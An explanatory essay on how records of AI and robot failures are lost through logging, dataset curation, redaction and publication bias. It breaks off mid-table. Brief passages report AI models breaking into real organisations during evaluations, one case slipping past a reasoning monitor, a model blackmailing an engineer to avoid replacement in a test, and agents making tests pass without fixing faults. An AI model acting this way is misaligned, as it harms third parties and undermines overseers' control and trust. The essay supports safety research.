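# Why AI failure data stays hidden from safety research, and how other fields got theirs disclosed

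## What AI failure data is and how it gets lost

AI failure data consists of records of an AI system or robot failing, nearly causing harm or acting outside its instructions, with enough context to study why. A record might be the transcript of a chatbot conversation, camera footage of a robot arm dropping a part, or the crash report that a self-driving car company files with a regulator. The companies and laboratories that built the systems hold most of these records. Researchers elsewhere see a small and usually flattering portion of them.

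Aviation and nuclear power systematically collect records of their failures. Sean McGregor had those industries in mind when he began work in 2018 on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and he expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this shared system has not come about in the way he hoped.

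An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, while the European Union's AI Act requires reports only after harm has happened. Exposure data is the count of miles, hours, tasks or conversations in which something could have gone wrong. Without it, researchers can't tell whether ten crashes happened because a fleet is dangerous or because it is very large.

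### Four records

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In one, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, got into a company's web application by well-known techniques, and stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the company was real. The transcript of that run is failure data, and the number of runs reviewed is exposure data.

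Robotics groups produce many failures because testing a robot means letting it attempt the same task many times. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released records of 3,118 attempts by seven control programs on twelve tabletop tasks. An operator had labelled 73% of the attempts as failures. On one task, pushing a cable into a holder, all 270 attempts failed. Each record holds three camera views, the positions of the arm's joints and the commands the program sent.

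Self-driving companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's report of a January 2026 crash in Austin, Texas. The coded fields record property damage, no reported injury, automated driving engaged and a speed of 0 mph. The red light at which the car was stopped and the involvement of a city bus appear only in the written narrative.

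People who assemble datasets for training other people's robots often keep little record of failed attempts. For *MiniVLA-Nav v1*, Al-Bustami and Kwon (2026) had a simulated robot drive up to named objects in an office, a hospital and two warehouses. Each attempt could end in success, a collision or a timeout, and they kept only the 1,174 successes. In the hospital and the larger warehouse, 40–60% of attempts succeeded. They kept 406 episodes from those two scenes, so they must have discarded somewhere between 270 and 610 failures there. The only traces of those failures are a line giving the success rates and an acknowledgement that the selection favours unobstructed paths.

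### From the event to the public

A failure has to get through six steps before an outside researcher can use it. Someone detects it, a system logs it, the holder keeps the log, someone writes it up, someone clears it for release, and someone publishes it. Different people decide at each step, and most of them are not thinking about safety research.

Detection depends on whoever sets up the monitoring and decides what triggers an alarm. Automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Victims sometimes miss them too. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its own first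 search had overlooked.

Engineers decide what a system logs before anything has failed. In the robot team's earlier paper, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), for example, operators moved the objects to a new random position before each attempt and did not record the position, so nobody can now find out whether the arms failed more often when an object lay near the edge of the workspace. With language models, the difficulty is often access or privacy. A company that builds a product on a model may be unable to see everything a user entered, and logging more would mean storing more of people's private conversations.

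The holder must then keep the log. A curator or project lead makes that decision, and in robotics they tend to delete failures. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, keeps a demonstration only if it gets full marks from the automatic scorer and passes several further checks. Otherwise, the episode is "discarded and collected again". The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which failed and nearly failed runs are often thrown away or only coarsely labelled.

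Writing up a failure means turning a log into an account of what went wrong, and company lawyers have a say in that. A court can compel a company to hand over such an account in a lawsuit. According to McGregor, many firms therefore collect "incident analogues", his term for user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes, but a bug report seldom contains the causal analysis an investigator would want, and a search for incidents may miss the report.

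An organisation can have good reasons not to clear data for release. Anthropic at first promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had broken into. The open version of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, omits 1,543,476 conversations that automatic filters had flagged as toxic, about a third of the total. Researchers must apply for the version that includes them, according to the dataset description in *WildChat 4.8M bucket*. The flagged conversations are presumably the ones many safety researchers would most like to read.

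Authors, reviewers and research managers decide what gets published. *ArmnetBench v0.1* compares itself with eight other real-world robot benchmarks, which its team chose as representative, and finds that none has released its test attempts with success and failure labels, although running a benchmark produces this data. For language models, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% at six universities. Secrecy alone can't explain such a low share at the universities, though Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack the data to do much better.

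### Unrecorded, withheld or closed

An outsider who looks for a record and finds nothing usually cannot tell which step stopped it. It makes a large practical difference.

Some data was never recorded, such as the object positions in the robot tests. The deleted demonstrations are, for practical purposes, in the same category. No law or new willingness to share can recover either, so the only remedy is to log and keep more data in future.

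Other data exists, but AI companies withhold it. Strauss and colleagues list what independent researchers lack: logs of user interactions, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal evaluation results. A company could release much of this now if it had enough reason to and a way to protect its users.

A regulator may also hold data that researchers cannot see. Tesla filed its robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA as the rules required, but marked the narratives as confidential business information, which is material a company asks a regulator to keep from the public. Electrek reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every narrative, and that it lifted the redactions on all 17 in May 2026. In a separate submission to the regulator, Tesla asked for confidential treatment "in perpetuity". Reports on its driver-assistance systems, which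 require a human at the wheel, remain almost entirely blacked out, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. In a case like this, researchers need a rule about what the regulator may pass on, because a new duty to report would add nothing for them.

### What selective release does to a failure rate

Losing records shrinks the evidence, and it also biases it, because failures drop out more often than successes. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all attempts fail, that each failure reaches the public with probability *r_f*, and that each success does so with probability *r_s*. Anyone who counts the public records will then see this failure rate:

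observed rate = *f*·*r_f* / (*f*·*r_f* + (1 − *f*)·*r_s*)

The failure rate in the public record is the number of failures made public divided by the number of all attempts made public. If 1,000 attempts have a true failure rate of 20%, and every success but only one failure in ten is made public, the record holds 800 successes and 20 failures. That gives a failure rate of about 2.4%, roughly an eighth of the true rate.

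A failure with a 70% chance of passing each of the six steps reaches the public about 12% of the time, so a release probability of 10% does not require a cover-up.

The distortion depends on the ratio of *r_f* to *r_s*. The public odds of failure (failures per success) equal the true odds multiplied by that ratio, which in the example gives 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Someone who knew the ratio could recover the true rate, but outsiders hardly ever know it. To them, a published failure rate of 2.4% is equally consistent with a developer who releases everything and whose system really does fail 2.4% of the time. Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. Under the release pattern above, a system that fails 20% of the time looks four times safer than one that fails 10% of the time and whose developer hides nothing.

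A public record that contains only successes or only failures doesn't give a failure rate. A success-only dataset has *r_f* = 0 and shows no failures, however many occurred. Leaving out failures can distort other statistics too. The robot in *MiniVLA-Nav v1* ends on average 0.967 metres from its target, but Al-Bustami and Kwon kept only runs that ended within one metre. A collection of crash reports has *r_s* = 0, so it contains only failures, and a reader has to get the exposure from another source.

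The formula also treats all failures as equally likely to become public. If severe or embarrassing failures become public less often than trivial ones, the public record will be wrong about the proportions of each kind as well as the total number.

### What safety research needs the records for

The most obvious use is estimating how often systems fail. Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 127 million miles when Fortune (2026) reported that they had cut injury-causing crashes by 80%, and that figure means little without the mileage. Even a disclosure that includes exposure data can leave the rate uncertain. Anthropic's first count found three incidents, or one in about 47,000 runs. But those incidents spanned six runs, so the rate was one run in 23,500. The fourth incident came from transcripts outside the original count, which was therefore missing both an incident and some runs.

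Researchers also need more than a label of "success" or "failure" to find causes. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* asks for the situation before the failure, the moment it began, its type and cause, how the state of the robot and the objects changed, any attempt at recovery and the final result. After Tesla's crash narratives became public, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relayed that at least two of the crashes had happened while a remote human operator was driving. In one, the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. A researcher who had only the crash count might well have blamed the software for these crashes.

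A third use is training automatic failure detectors. *FailureGen* (2026) tested one that watches video of a two-armed industrial robot. Trained on real recordings alone, the best version caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean runs. With 75 artificially generated failure clips added, it caught 33 and raised no false alarms. The gain is sizeable, though the test was small and covered a single recording session. The method still needs real failures, because it transfers their motion into recordings of successful runs, and the source collection held 35 real failures. Selvaraj and colleagues also warn that their recordings of successful runs end at completion while those of failures continue until the operator intervenes, so a carelessly trained detector could learn to recognise long videos rather than failures.

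Records of real failures can also show whether safeguards work. Anthropic ran its monitors over the transcripts of its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed one case because that reasoning included a persuasive argument that the model's surroundings were simulated. An invented test scenario might not have included that argument.

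### Why near misses matter when harm is rare

Serious harm is hopefully rare, which makes it slow to learn from. Suppose a system causes serious harm once in a million tasks. A developer who watches a million tasks has about a 37% chance of seeing no such harm, and can learn little about the rate from a single case. If there are 300 near misses for every harmful event, the developer should see around 300 of them in the same million tasks, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 6% and to look for patterns in their causes.

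The figure of 300 near misses per injury is the upper end of an estimate that Wei and Heim cite. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. That is between four and five harmless events for every harmful one, or more than eighty for every case of major harm. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what counts as harm, and the hospital figures include only what staff chose to report. No comparable data exists for AI, where Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Wei and Heim extend the comparison to AI only on the condition that it resembles healthcare or other industries in this respect. The numbers support collecting near misses, but not dividing a count of them by 300 to predict injuries. Near misses are useful for prevention only to the extent that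 they share causes with accidents.

Near misses are also easy to lose because they often trigger no duty to report. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) relayed accounts from former Tesla workers who labeled video from cars running the company's driver-assistance software. They described seeing cars crash into a concrete wall and nearly strike children. If the accounts are right, Tesla received the footage of the children, but NHTSA's order did not require the company to report it because the order covers crashes.

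## Why robot and agent datasets keep successes and drop failures

Curators who delete failed attempts often have a technical reason, which comes from the way many robots now learn. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task many times, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and a control program called a policy learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. The simplest version adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

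Σ log π_θ(*a_t* | *o_t*)

Here *o_t* is what the robot observed at moment *t*, *a_t* is what the demonstrator did, and π_θ(*a_t* | *o_t*) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The sum runs over every moment of every recording and does not depend on how each attempt ended. If an operator closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of a cup, training makes the policy more likely to do the same.

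The obvious fix is to weight each recording by 1 if the attempt succeeded and by 0 if it failed, which deletes the failures. But small errors carry a robot into situations that no successful demonstration contains, such as a position too close to an obstacle, so the policy has no training data for them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, attribute collisions by robots trained on demonstrations to this gap in the data.

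### Whether failed attempts spoil a policy

Including failures may do less damage than the formula suggests. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, recorded 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a cube. They trained a standard imitation policy five times from different random starting points and gave each version 100 attempts. On average, the policy succeeded 71.0% of the time when trained on the successes alone and 71.6% when trained on all 100 demonstrations, though results varied more between training runs when the failures were included.

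They then gave the policy a way to tell good demonstrations from bad ones. Each demonstration gets a small learned code that shifts which parts of the input the policy attends to, and training pushes the codes of successes and failures apart. At run time, the policy uses the code of the successful demonstration whose opening image looks most similar. This raised the success rate to 77.8%. Roughly half of the gain came from the codes, since the same design reached 74.2% when trained without failures. Adding only the ten failures that the model treated as most like successes gave 79.4%, while adding the ten least like successes gave 71.8%. Near misses seem to have been the most useful failures here, but these gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs, and the experiment covered only one simulated task.

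Wang and colleagues found more harm from carelessly mixing failed runs into training data. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms using 200,000 recorded steps, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. They used an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from the recordings, then trains the policy to imitate the more valuable actions more strongly.

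| Training method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation, successes only | 13.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 12.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions mixed in | 14.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions used only to estimate value | 10.9% |

Mixing probably backfired because the algorithm weights each action by an exponential of its estimated advantage. An exponential is never zero, so the policy still imitates the actions that led to collisions, though more weakly. The best version doesn't train the policy to imitate those actions and uses them only to mark dangerous situations as low in value. The differences are again modest, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

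Both experiments give curators a reason to keep failures out of the actions a policy copies, but not to delete the recordings, because the best method in each experiment needed them.

### Cost, damage and appearances

Failures are also harder to label. A program can label a successful demonstration by assuming that progress rose steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, progress may rise, fall and rise again, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) call such labels "ill-defined and costly to annotate" in *ROBOMETER*. They avoid this problem by training a model to judge which of two recordings does the task better. A successful demonstration always ranks above a failed attempt at the same task, so nobody has to score the failure. They trained the model on over a million recordings, deliberately including many failures.

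Robot time is expensive too. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* points out that every hour of real-robot recording needs hardware, an operator and somebody to reset the scene. A group on a fixed budget will therefore prefer recordings that its policies can copy. Failures can also break things. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) calls it "time-consuming and unsafe" to collect failures by letting policies run. Storage is probably a minor concern for compressed video, but a bigger one for groups that record depth, touch and force at high rates. Finally, a public dataset is publicity for the laboratory that made it, and recordings of repeated failures make the laboratory look less capable.

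### From a teleoperated episode to a public release

A failed attempt can drop out of a dataset at several stages, starting with recording. An operator who fumbles a grasp may start again, which leaves no record of the fumble.

Next, a person or a program decides whether the attempt succeeded, using rules that differ between datasets. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge robot success, draws on one collection in which the operator rates each run from 0 to 9. A 0 means a robot fault, a 1 means the robot completed its motion but missed the goal, and anything higher counts as success. For another collection, *FailBench* treats an episode as failed if annotators marked any frame as anomalous. A robot that dropped a part, picked it up and finished the job could count as a failure under this rule and a success under the first. Selvaraj and colleagues label 106 of their runs "suboptimal",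 a middle category, but the reward signal in their files is zero for these runs, as it is for outright failures.

Technical checks come next. A dropped cup and a frozen camera can both make an episode unsuccessful, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that only the recording of the dropped cup contains useful information about behaviour. It recommends removing corrupted recordings before anyone labels outcomes, so that genuine failures aren't discarded with them.

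Some groups screen out faulty recordings and failed attempts in the same review. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a collection of demonstrations by two-armed mobile robots, quality-control staff watched each video and checked it against twelve criteria, including sensor glitches, irregular motion, unintended contact, and failure at the task. The team then discarded the problem sequences or re-recorded missing data. Unintended contact is among the things a safety researcher would most want to see, but the curators treated it as a defect, like a bad sensor reading.

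Data can be filtered more selectively. For *Facet-0* (2026), a model for precise manipulation, curators cut out faulty segments, such as stretches where a sensor had saturated or the teleoperation link had failed, and kept the rest of the episode. They rejected a whole episode only when its data channels were too far out of sync. This preserved failures and recoveries for later training. They also logged each correction.

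In the last stage, packaging, the curators add written instructions, convert everything to a common format and publish it. Other groups then download the release and filter it again.

### What the large collections do with failures

The DROID collection shows why this second round of filtering matters. *DROID* (2024) describes 76,000 robot recordings, or 350 hours, from 52 buildings, and the release also contains failed runs. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two video models trained on DROID whose training data included 60 hours of failed attempts. By contrast, *The Matrix* (2024), a project on generating video of controllable worlds, removed the failed runs before training, and *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a filtered version with 74,604 episodes, all marked successful. Each group could choose whether to use the failures because DROID's curators had kept them and labelled the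 outcomes. People who start from the filtered version don't have the failures to use.

Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories and robots, is harder to use for studying failure. Pacaud and colleagues cite it among datasets that contain mostly successes. Liang and colleagues class it as expert data and assume that expert demonstrations end with the task complete. They would therefore train on any failure in the dataset as if it were a success.

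BridgeData V2, a large dataset from a single type of robot, supports both imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning, according to *Physical AI*. Some of its users therefore have a reason to want failed runs. But when Pacaud and colleagues wanted labelled failures, they made them from the dataset's successful recordings.

Robot datasets have kept outcomes before. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), a shared robot benchmark, released between 1,000 and 2,000 recordings per task with rewards attached and published the success rate. It also added random noise to some of the robot's movements for variety. More recently, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* converted 10,208 hours of existing robot data to a common format and found 135 hours with problems such as impossible jumps in motion. It published a mask marking the suspect frames, which users can apply when they train. Curators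 could label failed attempts in the same way, so that people training imitation learners can filter them out and safety researchers can find them.

### False successes

A success-only dataset can still contain failures. A simple automatic check often labels a robot's attempts as successes or failures, and it can pass an episode in which the task went wrong. Curators keep these false successes, and a policy trained on the dataset learns to copy them.

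Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot trying either to pass a cube from one arm to the other or to insert a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. A crude check based on the arms' movements flagged some attempts as successes, while the simulator recorded the true outcomes. Of the flagged successes, 238 of 500 (47.6%) were false in the cube task and 159 of 500 (31.8%) in the peg task.

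These percentages are a poor guide to how common false successes are on real robots, because Bedi provoked the failures, chose a loose check and used a single random seed. The detection results are more transferable. A detector using only joint movements caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but 65% with the peg, while one using the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. The joint-movement figures are optimistic, because they depend on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which noise in a real sensor would hide. To clean a dataset, a curator therefore needs the video and has to recheck episodes already labeled successful. Bedi notes that the big collections, including Open X-Embodiment, DROID and BridgeData V2, provide no measure of how accurate their annotations are.

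Recording a failure as a success also distorts the failure rate more than deleting it does, because it adds a success as well as removing a failure.

### The same filter in language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs that issue commands and read the results to carry out tasks such as repairing software. Developers often train them with rejection sampling. The model attempts each training task several times, an automatic checker scores the attempts (by running a software project's tests, for instance), and the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. This is the imitation formula with a weight of 1 for each attempt that passed and 0 for any other.

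This filter removes the most attempts from the hardest tasks. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, which would leave the task out of the training set entirely. Someone reading that set would never see the agent get stuck. False successes occur here too, such as when an agent makes the tests pass without fixing the fault.

Reinforcement learning can use failed runs, because it can lower the probability of the actions in them. This gives developers a reason to generate and score failures, but much less reason to keep the transcripts after training, and none to publish them. Developers of software agents also have a weaker technical excuse for discarding failures than robot developers do, because a failed software run doesn't break a gripper and usually doesn't need anyone to reset the scene.

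### Staged and synthetic failures

Researchers who can't find enough failures make their own. *FailBench* classifies failures as organic if they happened during ordinary attempts, planned if someone staged them, and synthetic if someone created them by altering a recording.

For *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) staged a collection called BotFails by having operators steer a robot through ten tasks, including pouring coffee, sorting screws and soldering. Some recordings contain real failures, such as a spilled cup, and others contain harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background.

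Their work also offers an argument against needing failure data, since their detector learns only from successful demonstrations and raises an alarm when something looks unfamiliar. Its builders therefore don't have to foresee every way of failing. But unfamiliar things aren't always dangerous, so they had to add a second model that interprets the images to tell spilled cups from passers-by. They still needed failures to test whether the whole system worked.

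The detector's score on staged failures was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 70.5 at spotting anomalies in BotFails and 86.7 on recordings of a policy soldering by itself. The two sets differ in both tasks and origin, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Rolland and colleagues say the policy's own runs contain fewer kinds of failure but better reflect real use.

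Pacaud and colleagues built GuardianFail-36k, a synthetic dataset of over 36,000 examples, from successful recordings. Half of the examples are failures. Some are faulty plans, with a step missing or in the wrong order, and others are faulty actions. In a simulator, they could make the gripper stay open or miss the object. They had fewer options with real recordings from BridgeData V2, because image-editing models cannot yet reliably produce physically realistic results. They either changed the written instruction so that it no longer matched the video, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. The half of the dataset built from real recordings therefore shows no object slipping from a gripper, unless it happened in a recording that counted as successful.

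The examples were still useful. Pacaud and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to detect failures, then let it interrupt a robot arm and prompt it to try again. Across three real tasks, the arm succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary trials without the detector and 44 of 60 with it. When people moved or swapped objects during the trial, the detector raised successes from 9 of 60 to 38 of 60. The mix of training sources affected accuracy. On RoboVQA, a test made of real footage, the model scored 75% before any training on failures, 66% after training on simulated failures alone and 85% after training on both kinds.

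Zheng and colleagues recorded about 200 hours of controlled robot failures, including missed grasps, slipping objects and unintended collisions. They used the recordings to train WorldLine, a model that predicts a video of what will happen if a robot carries out a given series of movements. They tested the model in a simulator by having two robot policies each propose 32 courses of action and using the predicted videos to pick one. Without the failure recordings in WorldLine's training, one policy's success rate fell from 62.4% to 51.6%, and the other's from 78.0% to 77.2%. They suggest that training on failures helps the model rank proposals, which matters more for some policies than for others.

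Made-up failures can thus train detectors and predictors, at least for the mishaps their makers thought of. Pacaud and colleagues compared their categories with failures by an actual policy and found a similar mix, but they checked only one policy, in a simulator. Researchers can't use a collection that is half failures by design to estimate how often robots fail. They also can't use it to discover kinds of failure that nobody has imagined, and finding those is the main reason to study records from real use.

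### Bystanders, injuries and harmful material

Some episodes should stay out of a public dataset however useful they might be. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in most countries, and a curator who finds any must remove and often report them. A video of a robot injuring someone shows an identifiable person who may never have agreed to be recorded. Robots also film people's homes, and DROID's scenes include kitchens and bedrooms.

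For most other material, curators don't need to delete the whole episode. They can blur a bystander's face, for example. Dropping every clip with a bystander would remove the encounters in which a robot might hurt somebody. It would also remove background passers-by, whom the detector in BotFails has to learn to ignore. *Facet-0* removed personally identifying content and gave the sites that collected the data pseudonyms. It also released its curation code and a data card, a document that describes the dataset, so outsiders can inspect the curation rules.

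Injury footage is better kept under restricted access, with the injured person's consent where possible. If a model has given working instructions for a weapon, a curator can cut the instructions and keep the request, a description of its type and the fact that the model complied, which is most of what researchers need to study safeguards. The case for removing insults and sexual language between adults is weaker. WildChat at least keeps flagged conversations available to people who apply for access, though an automatic filter that flags a third of a collection probably catches a lot of harmless material.

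Curators could nearly always publish a line of metadata for each episode they remove. It would give the reason for removal, the task, the version of the robot or model, the outcome, when things went wrong, whether a person was present and how severe any harm was. Outsiders could then calculate a failure rate from these lines and the total number of attempts, without seeing anyone's face. For robots, curators could often add joint positions and contact forces, which contain no images.

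This has limits. Bedi's peg task shows how much information can be lost when the video is withheld. The date and place of a rare accident may be enough to identify the victim, so curators would have to give those only roughly. For illegal images, even a detailed description may be too much, and curators should release at most a count by category.

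## Why failed experiments and unwelcome findings go unpublished

Publication bias is the distortion caused by publishing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. An academic whose method didn't work has to convince reviewers that the failure is informative, and papers about failed methods rarely help academics win jobs or grants. In machine learning, reviewers can also object that the method might have worked with different settings.

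Many researchers never write up studies that find no effect. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 studies that had gone through the same US survey programme, so they knew about studies that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found no effect. About two-thirds of those no-effect studies were never written up, so most of the loss happened before a reviewer saw anything.

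At a company, a paper usually also has to pass an internal release review. Managers, lawyers and communications staff may check it for trade secrets, personal data, legal risk and its effect on the company's image. They can approve it, ask for changes, delay it or reject it. Outsiders don't see the rejections, so they learn of them mostly from employees who talk to journalists.

### Reported restrictions at AI companies

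In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead. The Financial Times also described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

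According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said Google DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The work on OpenAI's models wouldn't have embarrassed Google, so reviewers were probably not protecting only the image of Google's own product. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved researchers' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities.

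Publication counts weakly support the report. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell at Microsoft and several universities, so a new policy can't be the whole explanation.

A company can also publish late. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over its delayed safety report on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind said it was meeting its commitments.

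In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on AI's negative effects, such as lost jobs. At least two employees had reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was the economics researcher Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

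OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). In an internal message quoted by WIRED, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. Whether this arrangement answers the complaint depends on who has the final say over publication.

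Two people told Huang and Weinberg that Meta had added a further review before its FAIR research laboratory could publish (*A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*). A spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing" (heise online, *FAIR*). Both statements can be true, because an extra review can slow or discourage a paper without stopping it.

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers accused of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation (Riley, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and gone outside established procedures. It has not indicated what the material was, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an unwelcome finding, a trade secret or both. In 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he later attributed the dismissal to sharing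 a safety document with outside researchers.

These accounts don't show how often companies block unwelcome findings. They come mostly from unnamed staff and a few former employees, and researchers whose papers were approved without trouble have little reason to talk to reporters.

### Lack of time, and embarrassing results that did come out

Much work probably goes unpublished because turning it into a paper takes too long. A result good enough to guide an engineering decision may need weeks of further experiments and writing before it is publishable, and by then the team has a new model to test. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it, but he did not allege that anyone was suppressing it. Some findings are also dangerous to release in full, such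 as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards.

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks), Anthropic said that in a fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has since published its account of models breaking into real organisations.

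Lack of time can still produce publication bias. A team that can write up only two of its ten results will tend to choose the two it is proudest of. An outsider could check for this by comparing how many favourable and unfavourable results a company releases, and how quickly, but would need a list of everything the company tested.

### What the companies' safety papers study

Strauss and colleagues counted published papers because they had no such list. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers written by staff at five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and the rest from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories, also with a language model. They split the credit for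 joint papers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper.

The companies' safety papers concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion or sycophancy (flattering the user), and none covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. But safety research made up 16% of the companies' output, compared with 12% of the universities'.

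The finding that 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues comes from a separate count. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight topics and found 67 such papers among the companies' 1,527, after adjusting for authorship. The 1,527 are all generative AI papers, not safety papers. The team's summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly treats them as safety papers when it states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns.

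The correct figure for safety papers is probably higher. Strauss and colleagues report the share of papers on each topic that counted as safety research. If those shares hold for the companies, about 32 of their 255 safety papers, or roughly 12%, covered these topics. The team also had two language models sort the papers on testing, and the models classified 15–35% of them as dealing substantively with systems already in use.

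The keyword search was also crude. For medical topics it looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would have missed a paper on dangerous drug doses that mentioned only "patients". It would also have counted a paper that mentioned finance only in passing. The sample left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. Most importantly for publication bias, a count of published papers can't show whether a company never studied a topic or studied it and didn't publish the results.

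### Picking the best of many scores

Companies can also be selective about the results of a single test. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. On its scale, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

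1 / (1 + 10^((*s_B* − *s_A*)/400))

where *s_A* and *s_B* are the two scores. A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52.4% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard under anonymous labels, see how each did and release only the best. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the team worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

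Picking the best score inflates it even if the variants are identical. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1,200, but the limited number of votes adds a random error to each measurement. The highest of *n* scores exceeds 1,200 on average by *c_n* × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and *c_n* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

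| Variants tested (*n*) | *c_n* | Average inflation if σ = 5 | Average inflation if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
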